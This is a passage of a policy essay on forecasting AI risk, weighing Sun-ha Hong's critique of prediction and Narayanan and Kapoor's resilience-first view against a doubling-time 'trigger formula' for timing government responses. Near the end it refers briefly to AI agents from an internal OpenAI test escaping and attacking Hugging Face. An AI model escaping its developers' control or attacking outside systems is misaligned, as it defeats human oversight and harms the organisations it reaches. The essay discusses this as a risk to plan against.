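In *Predictions Without Futures*, the media scholar Sun-ha Hong (2022) attacks the belief that better prediction will solve social problems. Hong argues that people come to see those problems only as things to calculate and control. Prediction never quite delivers the promised control, but repeated demonstrations of the technology sustain the belief whether or not the predictions are accurate. As a result, talk about an open technological future offers people more of the same.

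Hong's argument is mainly about AI as a tool for making predictions, but it also applies, with some stretching, to predictions about AI. A minister who asks when AI will surpass human experts has already half accepted that it will, and that governments can only prepare. The trigger formula has the same fault if people treat d as a fact of nature, because d depends partly on what companies decide and what the law lets them do.

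Planners can treat the doubling time, d, as something governments can influence. If a required waiting period lengthened it from four months to seven, a one-year response could start as late as 30 percent of the dangerous level, rather than one-eighth, and still finish in time. Forecasters can also give separate estimates for separate policies, as the grid operator RTE did for French electricity with and without new reactors. Legislators can then compare the policies, which a single forecast date would not let them do.

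This answers only part of Hong's objection. The calculation still treats AI as a quantity that rises towards a limit, and leaves out whether a benefits office should use AI at all. Someone has to raise that question before the planners start work, because none of the five questions covers it.

### Should resilience come first?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and institutions change their habits slowly. They think policy should concentrate on resilience, through measures that include stronger cyber defences, protection for whistle-blowers, better incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, partly because a society that relies on such restrictions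 is vulnerable if they fail.

Much of this advice holds even for people who expect faster change. Tested back-ups help a hospital whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped AI agent. Resilience also helps with the gradual danger, where the aim is to keep enough people and institutions able to manage without AI.

The argument from slow adoption is less convincing for a sudden loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so their escape did not depend on how quickly hospitals or ministries adopt AI. The attack ended without a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is what one would expect of a resilient system. But resilience alone is a poor plan for a harm that people cannot survive, which limits their proposal as it does Wildavsky's.

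The trigger formula suggests a way to combine the two positions. Securing a country's hospital networks might take three years. With a four-month doubling time, the work would have to begin at

2^(−36/4) = 1/512

of the dangerous level, which no test could recognise as a warning. Work that slow should start now, without a trigger. A company can revoke a model's internet access within minutes, so it can afford to wait for a sign, as long as somebody is watching for it and has permission to act.
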